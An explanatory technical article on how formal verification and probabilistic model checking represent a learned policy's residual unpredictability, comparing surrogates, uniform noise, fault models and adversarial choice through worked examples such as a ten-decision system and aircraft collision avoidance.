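# How to represent a learned policy's unpredictability in formal verification

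## Policies, formal models and what makes a result conservative

Formal verification of a learned policy uses exact calculation on a mathematical model to establish how a system controlled by that policy can behave, and in particular how likely it is to fail. A learned policy is a trained system, usually a neural network or a large language model, that maps what it observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. Examples include a network that steers a robot and a language model that decides which software tool to call next. Verification covers every run that the mathematical model allows, whereas testing samples some runs and counts the failures.

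The result is only as good as the formal model, and no model reproduces a large network in full. Engineers instead include a simplified version of the policy, called the surrogate, which may be as simple as a table with one action for each kind of situation. The policy's residual unpredictability is whatever part of its behaviour the surrogate does not determine. The formal model has to represent this unpredictability as random noise, ranges of probability, the choices of an adversary, or a stochastic model fitted to recorded behaviour.

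### From decisions to a probability

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over next states for every state and action. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the open-source verification tool Storm, uses the example of Orchard, a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. Four faces of the die name a fruit to pick, one moves the raven a step closer, and one shows a basket, which lets the player take any fruit. The probabilities come from the die, but the rules attach no probability to which fruit a player takes after rolling a basket. Such a choice is called nondeterminism.

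A policy for this MDP is a rule for the basket, such as "take from the fullest tree". A policy is memoryless if its choice depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it always picks the same action there. In formal methods, any rule that settles every nondeterministic choice is also called a scheduler. Policies and schedulers are mathematically the same kind of object, but it helps to keep the words apart because the learned policy is the one somebody will deploy, while the schedulers are all the possible ways to settle the choices the model leaves open.

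Once a policy fixes the choices, only chance remains, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a model in which each state has one fixed distribution over next states. Orchard under the fullest-tree rule is a Markov chain, since the die now decides everything. If the policy itself acts at random, its probabilities multiply with those of the environment:

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to s′. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gives a one-step example on a small grid. The policy picks "up" in cell A with probability 0.3, and "up" leads from A to B with probability 0.2, so the chain moves from A to B by this action with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

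Probabilistic model checking computes, from a formal model, the probability that a stated property holds. For the full Orchard game, a model of about 22,500 states, Storm gives 0.6314 as the players' best possible chance of winning. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) explains that the tool solves for this number on the whole model, up to a small numerical error, and does not estimate it from simulated runs. A Markov chain has one such probability, but an MDP has a highest and a lowest, Pmax and Pmin, taken over all schedulers. An Orchard player cares about Pmax because the player makes the choices. Someone verifying a policy whose behaviour the model leaves partly open does not control how the open parts are resolved, so they have to look at whichever value is worse.

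### Properties and horizons

Whether the upper or lower end of a probability range is the bad one depends on the property. Gross gives two requirements for a robot. It must collide with probability at most 0.01, and it must reach its goal without colliding with probability at least 0.99. The verifier therefore needs an upper limit on the probability of a collision and a lower limit on the probability of reaching the goal without one. The two requirements are different, because a robot that never moves may meet the first but will never reach its goal.

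Properties can also be bounded, covering a fixed number of steps k (the horizon), or unbounded, concerning whether something ever happens. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) defines the failure probability for a bounded horizon on a Markov chain recursively. The probability is 1 in a failure state. In any other state, it is 0 if no steps remain, and otherwise it is the average, over possible next states, of the failure probability with one step fewer to go.

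Small failure probabilities compound under this recursion. A failure chance of one in a thousand per step becomes about 1% over ten steps, 63% over a thousand, and certainty if the process never stops. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) makes the related point that a policy can pass a robustness check at every step and still become unsafe over a long run as errors build on one another. A failure probability therefore means little without the horizon it covers.

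### Where the residual unpredictability comes from

The most obvious source of unpredictability is the policy's own sampling. Many networks compute probabilities for their actions and then draw one. A surrogate that keeps only the most probable action omits this randomness, which can change the verification result. Gross and Spieker verified a policy for Crazy Climber, a game in which the player climbs a wall under falling objects. The probability of a collision was 0 when the policy always took its most probable action and 1 when they used its full action probabilities. The difference was probably so large because the property had no time limit, so a small recurring chance of collision would add up to certainty over time. In two other games, Freeway and Avoidance, the surrogate and the full model gave matching results for the main property. Using the surrogate is therefore sometimes harmless,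 but one can confirm this only by building the full model too.

Language models also sample their output, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) made such models verifiable by fixing the random seed, so that the same prompt always produced the same answer. The software they used to run the models didn't provide token probabilities. Their results are exact for the seeded policy, but don't apply to the same model run without the seed, because that is a different policy.

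Turning sampling off does not remove all the variation. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small language model at temperature zero, where it always picks the highest-scoring token. They processed the same sequences first alone and then in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 of 32,640 token choices, while rerunning each sequence alone changed none. The changes come from rounding. The hardware adds numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and this can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. The rate is low, but one changed token can alter everything after it. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the generated sequences differed between the single and batched runs when the model had not been trained to resist the effect.

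Grouping states adds another kind of variation. Real states are often continuous (positions, speeds, angles), and a model checker needs finitely many, so engineers collect similar real states into one abstract state. The policy may treat members of the group differently, and it then looks erratic in the model even if it is perfectly regular, because the model no longer contains the detail that explains its behaviour. Bacci and Parker observe that trained policies tend to have very different action probabilities from state to state, which makes the problem worse. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) explains that a cautious analysis must treat a dangerous action as possible throughout an abstract state if the network takes it in even one small part, which raises the computed risk.

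When engineers cannot read the action probabilities directly from the network, they estimate them from recorded runs, and the limited data introduce error. The monitoring method in *ProbGuard* (2025) therefore learns a Markov chain from traces of an AI agent's behaviour with a stated error and confidence level. Rare actions are hard to estimate because they may not appear in the data. An action with probability 0.01 has a 60% chance of being absent from 50 recorded decisions. Small errors in individual transition probabilities can also accumulate along a path into a large error in the final value, as Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

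Memory is a more serious problem for the framework, because Gross and Spieker's method requires a policy that acts on the current state alone. A language-model agent also acts on its conversation, earlier tool results and past mistakes, so it may act differently in the same state after a different history. A policy with memory can still be described by a Markov chain, but as Suilen and colleagues explain, the chain's states are then whole histories, and there are infinitely many of them. If a surrogate leaves out the history, behaviour that depends systematically on the past appears as variation with no visible cause.

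Finally, a policy's surroundings change. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out that a fixed seed cannot keep a web page unchanged or stop an outside service from timing out. To replay a run, they propose freezing the tool outputs as well, which is possible in a laboratory but not in deployment. Marzari and colleagues add that a policy shapes the states it encounters. Action frequencies measured under one set of conditions may not carry over once the policy's own actions, or someone else's, have changed those conditions.

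### Randomness in the world and ignorance of a probability

These sources of unpredictability do not all need the same mathematics. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, illustrate the difference with a car. If the same force is applied to the car many times, it reaches a slightly different speed each time, for reasons too complicated to track. This randomness in the world is called aleatoric uncertainty, and a probability distribution describes it well. Now suppose that the car's mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg. The mass does not vary from run to run, so this uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and is called epistemic. Putting a distribution on the possible masses is logically justified only with information about which masses are likelier.

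*Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) considers a drone that flies in wind and whose mass is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. The paper models the wind with probabilities but requires the guarantee to hold for every mass in the range, without assigning probabilities to the masses. Assigning them could hide a serious risk. Suppose that a controller crashes the drone whenever its mass exceeds 1.2 kg. Spreading probability evenly over the range gives a crash probability of 0.1, but the drone's mass is fixed, so it crashes either on every flight or on none. If the drone is heavier than 1.2 kg, the 0.1 figure is far too low.

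A learned policy can involve both randomness and ignorance. If it takes some action with probability 0.03, the draw is random. Not knowing whether the probability is 0.03 or 0.06 is ignorance, which more test runs will reduce. The batch effect in language models is harder to classify. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty stress that a given batch shape always produces the same rounding, so they describe the effect as a small set of arithmetic paths, not as noise. They still describe its size statistically, because the person sending a request cannot control which path the computation takes. Unless someone has measured how often each batch shape occurs, the effect is better encoded as nondeterminism, which assumes no probabilities.

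A model that contains both probabilities and nondeterminism has no single probability of failure. Benveniste and Raclet (2022), in *Mixed Nondeterministic-Probabilistic Automata*, give the example of a sensor that breaks with probability one in a million per step and a backup whose arrival time has no assigned probability. They define the risk of a missed alarm pessimistically, treating the nondeterminism as an adversary. Model checkers apply the same idea when they compute the worst case over all schedulers.

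### Conservative, optimistic and useful results

A result is conservative if it never makes the system look safer than it is, and optimistic if it does. Whether a figure is conservative or optimistic depends on the property. A conservative figure is at or above the true probability when the property is a failure, and at or below it when the property is reaching a goal.

Besides verifying their trained policies, Gross and Spieker ran the model checker on the whole environment with the action choices left open. This gave a probability of 1.0 for reaching the far side of the road in Freeway, where the trained policy achieves 0.7, and 1.0 for a collision in Avoidance, where the policy's figure is 0.84. Both results overestimate the policy's probability. The overestimate is cautious in Avoidance because a collision is undesirable, but in Freeway it makes the policy look better than it is. Whether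 a method is conservative therefore depends on the property being checked, even when a paper calls its method conservative without naming one.

What makes a result conservative by construction is an inclusion. Let M be the set of behaviours that the model allows, and suppose that the true behaviour D* belongs to M. Then

P(failure under D*) ≤ the largest P(failure under D) over all D in M

P(goal under D*) ≥ the smallest P(goal under D) over all D in M

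The proof is that the largest value in a set is at least as large as the value of any member. For the same reason, if M′ contains M, the worst case over M′ is at least as pessimistic as the worst case over M. Enlarging the set therefore keeps the result conservative but may make it less precise.

The game Orchard illustrates the principle. Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face of the die vary from 5/36 to 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6. With best play, the chance of winning is 0.4315 if the die's probabilities work against the players and 0.7961 if they work in the players' favour. The fair die is in this set, so its chance of winning, 0.6314, lies between those two values. Bacci and Parker prove that, for a learned policy, the highest failure probability in the model is an upper bound on the true one if the model's ranges contain the policy's real action probabilities and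 its abstract transitions contain the real ones. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same reasoning with a plain MDP.

The inequality is guaranteed only if M contains D* as a whole, including the environment and memory. If M contains only memoryless behaviours and the real policy reacts to its history, the inequality may fail, even if the numbers look pessimistic. If the inclusion is inferred from data and holds with 95% confidence, the conclusion also holds with 95% confidence.

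A model with one fixed distribution has no such protection, because its set has a single member and the inclusion holds only if that distribution is exactly right. The computed failure probability may still be higher than the true one, by luck or because an engineer deliberately guessed high, but we can't tell from the calculation whether it is too high or too low.

A conservative bound can be too loose to be useful. For example, every system has a failure probability of at most 1. Bacci and Parker found that simple ways of building their abstraction produced bounds too high to be useful, and much of their method consists of splitting abstract states to narrow the ranges. If the limit is 0.1 and the conservative upper bound is 0.4, the policy may or may not meet the limit. Showing that it breaks the limit requires a lower bound on the failure probability, which the same analysis does not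 necessarily provide. Bacci and Parker warn that the smaller of the two values they compute may not be a lower bound.

### The ten-decision example

A small example is enough to compare the encodings. A system makes ten decisions in a row, all in the same abstract state, and has five actions to choose from each time. One action proceeds safely, one is fatal, and the other three are harmless deviations that only use up a decision. The system fails if it takes the fatal action in any of the ten decisions and succeeds otherwise.

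The surrogate always proceeds safely. The true policy behaves as follows, independently at each decision:

| Action | Surrogate | True policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed safely | 1 | 0.95 |
| Fatal action | 0 | 0.03 |
| Harmless deviations, together | 0 | 0.02 |

Write p(k) for the probability that the true policy fails within k decisions. With no decisions left, p(0) = 0. Each decision is fatal with probability 0.03, and otherwise the system carries on with one decision fewer, so p(k) = 0.03 + 0.97 · p(k − 1). This gives 0.03 after one decision and 0.059 after two. In general p(k) = 1 − 0.97^k, and so

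p(10) = 1 − 0.97^10 = 0.263

More than one run in four ends in failure, and the system reaches its goal with probability 0.737. A model checker given only the surrogate computes a failure probability of 0 and a goal probability of 1, both optimistic. The policy departs from the surrogate in 5% of its decisions, and three in five of those departures lead to failure. The encodings differ in how much of this information they use and in what they assume about the rest, so they produce different results for the same policy.

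## Uniform noise and other fixed error probabilities

### Verifying only the likeliest action

The simplest way to treat residual unpredictability is to ignore it and verify the surrogate as if it were the policy. Gross and Spieker's full results on Crazy Climber, Freeway and Avoidance show the errors this can cause. They trained the policies with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and checked each property with only the policy's most likely action, with its true action probabilities, and with every action allowed.

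| Property | Likeliest action only | True action probabilities | All actions open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaches the far side | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Freeway: turns back to the start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Crazy Climber: collision | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Avoidance: collision within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.0 |

Always taking the most likely action gave a wrong answer only in Crazy Climber. In Avoidance, this surrogate had 625 states and the model with true probabilities had 15,625, so the surrogate left out 96% of the states the policy could reach. The two models' collision probabilities still agreed to two decimal places, so either the policy rarely enters the missing states or they are about as dangerous as the others.

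The surrogate is much faster to check. The Avoidance result took 1.5 seconds using only the most likely action and about 22 minutes using the true probabilities, which Gross and Spieker could read directly from the network. When an engineer can't read them, or the larger model takes too much computation, the next simplest option is to keep the surrogate and add errors to it at a fixed rate.

### Adding an even draw

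Under uniform noise, an action drawn evenly from all n available actions replaces the surrogate's action with a fixed small probability ε:

π_ε(a | s) = (1 − ε) · σ(a | s) + ε / n

Here σ(a | s) is 1 if a is the surrogate's action in state s and 0 otherwise. The noisy policy and the environment together still form a Markov chain, and the engineer chooses only one number.

In the ten-decision example, a natural choice for ε is 0.05, the rate at which the true policy departs from the surrogate. Each of the five actions then receives 0.05 / 5 = 0.01 from the draw. The fatal action has probability 0.01 at each decision, and the probability of failure within ten decisions is

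1 − 0.99^10 = 0.096

The true risk is 0.263, so this model underestimates it by almost two thirds. It also overestimates the probability of reaching the goal, giving 0.904 instead of 0.737.

A small part of the gap arises because the draw in the formula includes the surrogate's own action. One replacement in five therefore changes nothing, and the noisy policy departs from the surrogate in 4% of decisions instead of 5%. If the draw covers only the other four actions, the fatal action has probability 0.0125 and the failure probability rises to 0.118. The choice matters more when there are fewer actions. With only two, including the surrogate's action halves the rate of departures. A noise level of 5% is therefore ambiguous unless the engineer also states which actions the draw includes.

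The rest of the gap arises because uniform noise splits ε evenly among the actions, which makes one departure in four fatal, compared with three in five for the true policy. Raising ε to 0.15 would give the fatal action its correct probability of 0.03 and reproduce the figure of 0.263. But harmless departures would then occur in 9% of decisions instead of 2%, so the model would be wrong about any property that depends on wasted time. An engineer would also need to know the fatal rate already to pick 0.15.

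Uniform noise can also overstate the risk. If all the true policy's departures were harmless, its failure probability would be 0, but the same noise model would still give 0.096. Uniform noise is therefore not guaranteed to be either conservative or optimistic. With ε at 0.05, it overstates the risk in this example if the true policy takes the fatal action in fewer than 1% of decisions and understates it if the policy does so more often.

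Uniform noise is exactly right when the controller's own software sometimes picks actions uniformly at random. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms do this with a small probability during training, in order to explore. The controllers in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, trained with an exploration rate that fell to 0.01 and stayed there. If someone deployed one with exploration still on, uniform noise with ε = 0.01 would describe its random actions correctly.

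### The argument from indifference

Usually nobody has programmed the policy to err evenly, and the case for an even draw rests on ignorance. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The surrogate is wrong about the policy's action with probability ε.
2. Nobody knows which action the policy takes when the surrogate is wrong.
3. If no evidence favours one alternative over another, all of them deserve equal probability.
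4. The alternatives are the actions listed in the model.

Each action should therefore receive ε / n. Philosophers call the third premise the principle of indifference. It has some appeal, since any uneven split seems to imply knowledge the engineer does not have.

The premise about the list of actions is the weakest. The number of actions depends on how somebody designed the system's interface, and the even draw makes the computed risk depend on that design too. If the designer of the ten-decision system adds five harmless actions that the true policy never uses, the policy's behavior doesn't change, but the fatal action's share of the draw falls from 0.01 to 0.005 and the computed failure probability falls from 0.096 to 0.049. With 50 actions, one of them fatal, the computed failure probability is 0.010. If the designer instead merges the three original harmless deviations into a single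 action called "other", it rises to 0.155.

| Actions in the model | Fatal action, per decision | Computed failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (harmless deviations merged) | 0.0167 | 0.155 |
| 5 (original example) | 0.01 | 0.096 |
| 10 (five harmless actions added) | 0.005 | 0.049 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

The true value is 0.263 in every row. This is a practical problem for a language-model agent, whose actions may be software tools. Giving the agent forty more read-only tools would make it look safer under uniform noise, even if it deleted the wrong file just as often.

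The premise of ignorance is also doubtful, because engineers often know something about how a trained policy errs. If the network computes action probabilities, they are rarely equal. Rounding in a language model switches the output between two nearly tied tokens and almost never produces a token that scored far lower. If the variation comes from grouping states, the deviation is whatever action the network takes elsewhere in the abstract state, and the engineer can often find out what that is. Training also tends to produce systematic errors. A network that has learned to misjudge the distance to a wall will steer the same wrong way whenever it approaches one, which is most dangerous when it steers into the wall.

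Even if the engineer knows nothing about which action replaces the surrogate's, equal probabilities describe only that ignorance, while the model checker treats them as frequencies. Suppose that whenever the true policy departs from the surrogate, it takes the same action, and nobody knows which of the other four it is. Three of the four possible policies never fail, and the remaining one fails far more often than the 0.118 computed by spreading the departures evenly. None of them has the computed failure probability, just as no drone in the earlier example crashed on a tenth of its flights. The engineer could instead assign no probabilities to the replacement actions and let an adversary pick one, as the contamination model does.

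Uniform noise is a reasonable stress test. If one surrogate's failure probability rises from 0 to 0.3 at ε = 0.01 and another's rises only to 0.02, the first operates closer to unsafe states and deserves more attention. But this comparison only shows how well each surrogate tolerates random errors. It does not give the probability that the deployed policy will fail.

### Noise without a time limit

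Over a fixed number of steps, a little noise can only make a limited difference. The noisy model and the bare surrogate behave identically until the first replacement, so over k steps their probabilities for any property differ by at most the chance that a replacement occurs:

| P_noisy − P_surrogate | ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^k

With ε = 0.001 and ten steps, the bound is about 0.01. But it approaches 1 as the number of steps k grows, and for a property with no time limit, even a tiny ε can change a probability from 0 to 1.

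Suppose a robot stands in front of a closed door and its surrogate always selects "wait" because of a flaw in training. One of the robot's five actions opens the door and completes the task, while the other four leave the robot where it is. Under the surrogate alone, the robot reaches its goal with probability 0. With uniform noise at ε = 0.05, it opens the door with probability 0.01 at each step. The chance that it has not done so after k steps is 0.99^k, which tends to zero, so the robot eventually reaches its goal with probability 1. If ε is one in a million, the average wait is about five million steps, but the probability is still 1.

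If the real policy is as stuck as its surrogate, this result is far too optimistic. The model would satisfy a requirement that the robot reach its goal with probability at least 0.99, even though the real robot would stand at the door forever. The calculation is correct, because a process with a constant chance of escape at every step eventually escapes. But it assumes that the real policy can slip in this way and that its chance of doing so is independent at every step, and the independence assumption is false for errors that persist over time.

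Now suppose that one of the other actions sends the robot down a staircase. At each step the door and the staircase are equally likely, so the robot completes its task with probability 0.5 and falls with probability 0.5. The value of ε cancels out:

(ε / 5) / (ε / 5 + ε / 5) = 1 / 2

The probability of success is the same whether the noise level ε is 5% or one in a billion. If the designer splits the staircase action into "step down left" and "step down right", it drops to one third. The result depends entirely on the number of actions, so measuring ε more carefully would not improve it.

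In Crazy Climber the jump from 0 to 1 was correct, because the policy drew its actions at random. An engineer can guard against an artificial jump by giving the property a time limit. For the robot at the door with no staircase, with ε = 0.05, the probability of reaching the goal is 0.096 within ten steps and 0.63 within a hundred. These probabilities still depend on an invented error rate, but they at least change with it. Computing the property at ε = 0 is also useful. If the result jumps as soon as ε is above zero, it depends on the noise and not on the surrogate.

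### Errors that depend on the state and the action

An engineer who knows which slips are likely can replace the even split with a separate fixed distribution for each situation. *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning* (Yu, Zhu et al., 2024) develops this version for planning. The name comes from game theory, where a player with a trembling hand sometimes makes an unintended move. LTLf is a logic for stating goals about finite sequences of events, such as "eventually finish the arch".

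For each state s and intended action a, Yu and colleagues define err(s, a), a probability distribution over the actions that the agent may actually issue. In their example, the agent has three actions and err(s, a) = [0.9, 0.04, 0.06] when it intends the first, so it issues the first with probability 0.9 and the other two by mistake with probabilities 0.04 and 0.06. If each action leads to a definite next state, the probability of moving to a state is the total probability of the actions that lead there. The result is an ordinary MDP. Yu and colleagues stress that the error lies in the agent's choice of action, not in how the world carries it out. Both kinds of error become transition probabilities, but an engineer would estimate the first from the agent's behavior and the second from the environment's.

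Uniform noise is the special case in which every error distribution gives all wrong actions the same probability. The general form can give the exact failure probability, but it needs accurate numbers. In the ten-decision example, assigning probabilities of 0.95 to proceeding, 0.03 to the fatal action and 0.02 to the harmless deviations together gives the true failure probability of 0.263. Moving one percentage point from the fatal action to the harmless deviations lowers the result to 0.183.

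Yu and colleagues use a robot that builds an arch from blocks. When it intends to move a block, it may pick up a different one or put it in the wrong place, whereas the intention to do nothing never goes wrong. A human shares the workspace and may move blocks too. The planner has no probabilities for the human, so it treats the human as an adversary and looks for the robot strategy with the best guaranteed chance of success:

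V(s) = maxₐ Σ_Θ T(s, a, Θ) · min V(s′) over s′ in Θ

V(s) is the guaranteed probability of finishing from state s. Each Θ corresponds to one action the robot might actually issue and contains the states the human can bring about after it. T(s, a, Θ) is the probability that the robot issues that action when it intends a. The formula averages over the actions the robot might issue and takes the worst case over the human's moves. To verify a fixed policy, one would drop the maximum and set a to the surrogate's action.

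In one sample run, the robot tries to place a blue block in the base of the arch but puts it elsewhere, and the human then drops a red block into the gap. The robot removes the red block and eventually completes the arch. The experiments measure how well the computation scales for arches of two to six blocks. They limit the number of human moves because a human with unlimited moves could prevent the robot from ever finishing. With five blocks, raising that limit from three moves to eight increased the model from 1,724 to 3,879 states and the time to compute a strategy from 46 to 347 seconds. The experiments show that a planner can use given error probabilities, but they do not establish that good ones can be obtained, because they do not compare the probabilities with a real robot's errors.

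Obtaining these probabilities is the main difficulty for a learned policy. A surrogate for Freeway, with 496 reachable states and three actions, would need two free numbers per state, or 992 in all. If an engineer can read them from the network, the true action probabilities can go straight into the Markov chain and no error model is needed. Otherwise the engineer has to estimate or guess them, and someone reading the model can't tell the guessed numbers from measured ones.

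### Faults in carrying out an action

An engineer can shorten the list of numbers by modelling only certain kinds of fault. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the network always picks the same action in a given state, and randomness enters only when the hardware executes it. The fault model assigns to each action a distribution over the sequences of actions that may result, including the empty sequence. An action a that fails with probability p has

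f(a)(nothing happens) = p and f(a)(a) = 1 − p

The paper's other example is a "sticky" action, which happens twice with probability p and once otherwise. The probabilities depend on the intended action but not on the state.

The experiments used only sticky actions, with p = 0.2, on two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart. The controllers had trained with the same faults. The method groups continuous states into boxes, treats the grouping as nondeterminism and computes the highest probability of failure within seven steps. The pendulum model had up to about 160,000 states, or 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting boxes to sharpen the result, and the analysis took roughly 50 minutes. The cart model had up to about 75,000 states and took about 30 minutes. For some starting positions of the pendulum, the upper bound on the failure probability was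 zero despite the faults.

Those bounds are conservative about the grouping of states, since they take the worst case over each box, but not about the faults. The value 0.2 is an input, and the proof depends on it being correct and on the real faults being of the kind described. In the ten-decision example, the same fault models give a failure probability of 0 for every value of p. If proceeding safely fails to execute, the system only loses a decision, and if it happens twice, the system is still safe. Neither fault model covers a policy that sometimes chooses the fatal action, however large p is, whereas uniform noise gives every action some probability. A fault model can describe a worn motor far better than uniform noise can, but it covers the network's own wrong choices only if somebody includes them.

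### Even draws hidden in simulators

Uniform noise can also enter a model without anyone choosing it. Statistical model checking estimates the probability of a property by simulating many runs and counting how many satisfy it, which avoids storing every state. But the simulator has to resolve each nondeterministic choice it reaches. One easy way is to pick uniformly at random among the options, which is the same as adding uniform noise with ε = 1 at every such choice.

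Research on statistical model checking has long treated unresolved nondeterminism as a problem. The overview *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) treats each run as a coin toss with a fixed chance of success, and an unresolved choice leaves that chance undefined. *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) states that the method cannot be applied to an MDP until something resolves the nondeterminism. *Partial Order Methods for Statistical Model Checking and Simulation* (Bogdoll, Ferrer Fioriti and colleagues, 2011) warns that simulation gives sound results only for purely random models, whereas most models in verification contain nondeterminism.

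If an engineer leaves all five actions open in the ten-decision example, the failure probability can be anything from 0, if the system never takes the fatal action, to 1, if it takes it at once. A simulator that chooses uniformly among the actions takes the fatal one with probability 0.2 per decision, so its estimate converges on 1 − 0.8^10 = 0.893. With five extra harmless actions, the estimate converges on 1 − 0.9^10 = 0.651. More runs narrow the confidence interval around the estimate but don't move it closer to the minimum or the maximum, which are the values a verifier needs.

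Sometimes the keyword that declares the model type determines whether a tool resolves choices uniformly at random. Parker (2024), in *Probability queries for non-determistic transition systems*, a discussion on the user forum of the model checker PRISM, confirms that if several commands within one module apply in the same state of a Markov chain model, PRISM selects among them uniformly at random. Plasma Lab's *Probability estimation for MDPs* describes the same rule in its simulator documentation for models declared as Markov chains. For a model declared as an MDP, Plasma Lab instead picks a random scheduler for each run, by default a memoryless one.

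Those two kinds of randomness give very different results. A memoryless scheduler makes the same choice every time it returns to a state, and all ten decisions in the example happen in one abstract state. If the five possible schedulers are equally likely, one run in five takes the fatal action immediately and the rest never do, so the estimate is 0.2. Choosing uniformly at random at each decision gave 0.893. Neither figure describes the learned policy, because neither calculation uses its action probabilities.

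Bogdoll and colleagues proposed a sound alternative for choices that do not affect the result. Hartmanns and Timmer explain in *On-the-fly Confluence Detection for Statistical Model Checking* that when the simulation reaches an open choice, the tool checks whether it can follow one option and ignore the others without changing the result. This is often possible when two independent components can act in either order. Hartmanns and Timmer extend the idea to some choices inside a single component. If even one choice fails the check, the whole analysis fails. A choice between a safe action and a fatal one always fails, so the method cannot settle what a learned policy might do.

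Henriques, Martins and colleagues, in *Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes*, allow choices that affect the property's probability. Their algorithm first resolves the nondeterminism at random, then uses repeated rounds of sampling to learn which choices make the property more likely, so the random draws are only the start of a search for the worst case. Hartmanns and Timmer note that its answer converges on the true maximum as the number of runs grows, but without a definite error bound at any given point. In the ten-decision example, with every action available, the search would converge on a scheduler that takes the fatal action at the first decision, giving a failure probability of 1.

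## Adversarial choice, unlimited and limited

### Leaving every action open

When a model is small enough to store, a model checker can find the worst case exactly, without sampling. The engineer lists the available actions in every state and attaches no probabilities to them. The tool then settles each choice in whatever way makes failure most likely, as if an adversary controlled the system. Write F(s, k) for the highest probability of failure from state s with k steps left. It follows the same recursion as the failure probability of a Markov chain, but with a maximum over actions:

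F(s, k) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) · F(s′, k − 1)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In the ten-decision example, the adversary takes the fatal action at the first decision, so the failure probability is 1.

The formula contains the environment's probabilities T but nothing about the learned policy, so a carefully trained network and one with random weights would get the same result. Gross and Spieker describe a check that allows every action as a check of the environment, not of the trained policy. Such a check is still sufficient if its worst case is acceptable. If no sequence of actions lets a robot arm reach outside its cage, people outside the cage are safe from it under any policy, including a retrained one.

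When the property is reaching a goal, the maximum over schedulers is optimistic, as the Freeway result showed, so a conservative bound requires the minimum. In the ten-decision example, the maximum probability of reaching the goal is 1 and the minimum is 0, while the true policy reaches it with probability 0.737.

Piribauer (2024), in *Demonic variance and a non-determinism score for Markov decision processes*, defines a score for how much open choices, rather than chance, account for the spread in a model's outcomes. The score compares the largest variance that a single scheduler can produce with the demonic variance, which is half the largest expected squared difference between two independent runs, each with its own scheduler. It is the difference between the two, divided by the single-scheduler maximum. Piribauer proves that the demonic variance is between one and two times that maximum,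 so the score lies between 0 and 1. Suppose failure counts as 1 and success as 0 in the ten-decision example with every action open. A single scheduler produces a variance of at most 1/4, by failing half the time. Two schedulers, one that always fails and one that never does, give a demonic variance of 1/2, so the score is 1, the highest possible.

### Only the actions the network can produce

One improvement is to let the adversary choose only among actions that the policy might take. Gross and Spieker's method builds a model with this restriction as an intermediate step. It first keeps only the actions to which the policy gives a positive probability, then multiplies in the probabilities. An engineer who trusts the list of possible actions but not the exact probabilities could stop after the first step.

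The restriction often removes very little, because networks that output action probabilities usually compute them with softmax, which gives every action a probability above zero. In all four of Gross and Spieker's checks, the model built from the policy's possible actions had exactly as many states as the model with every action open. In the ten-decision example, the true policy takes the fatal action with probability 0.03, so the adversary may still take it and the result is still 1. Dropping actions with probabilities below a threshold such as 1% would shrink the model, but the result would no longer be conservative unless the engineer accounted for the dropped probability another way.

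The restriction is more useful for a network that always takes the same action in a given exact state. The adversary then has a choice only because the model groups states together. Katz, Julian and colleagues developed this approach in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* and applied it to networks that tell a pilot whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The networks choose among nine instructions once a second. The failure is a near mid-air collision, where the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

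The method divides the possible inputs into boxes called cells. For each cell c, a tool for analysing neural networks finds the set A(c) of actions that the network could output somewhere in the cell. The model checker then computes

P(c) = max Σ T(c′ | c, a) · P(c′), with the maximum over actions a in A(c)

This calculation has a second adversary, because different points in a cell may move to different cells even under the same action and random acceleration. The method assigns the full probability of each random outcome to the most dangerous cell that any point in the original cell could reach. Both adversaries have less influence as the cells shrink, so the algorithm splits cells where the choice makes a large difference.

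Katz and colleagues measured the effect of splitting on a simplified problem in which the other aircraft descends at a fixed 90 feet per second. Each bound below is the highest across all cells at 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

| Where the algorithm splits cells | Cells | Model-checking time | Bound on collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the network's action changes | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
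| Also where the risks of possible next cells differ by over 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| The same, with a threshold of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Also where the risks of possible actions differ by over 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

Extra splitting to separate the network's actions lowered the bound only from 0.0305 to 0.0268. Most of the excess came from uncertainty about where in a cell the aircraft was, so locating the network's decision boundaries was not enough for a useful bound.

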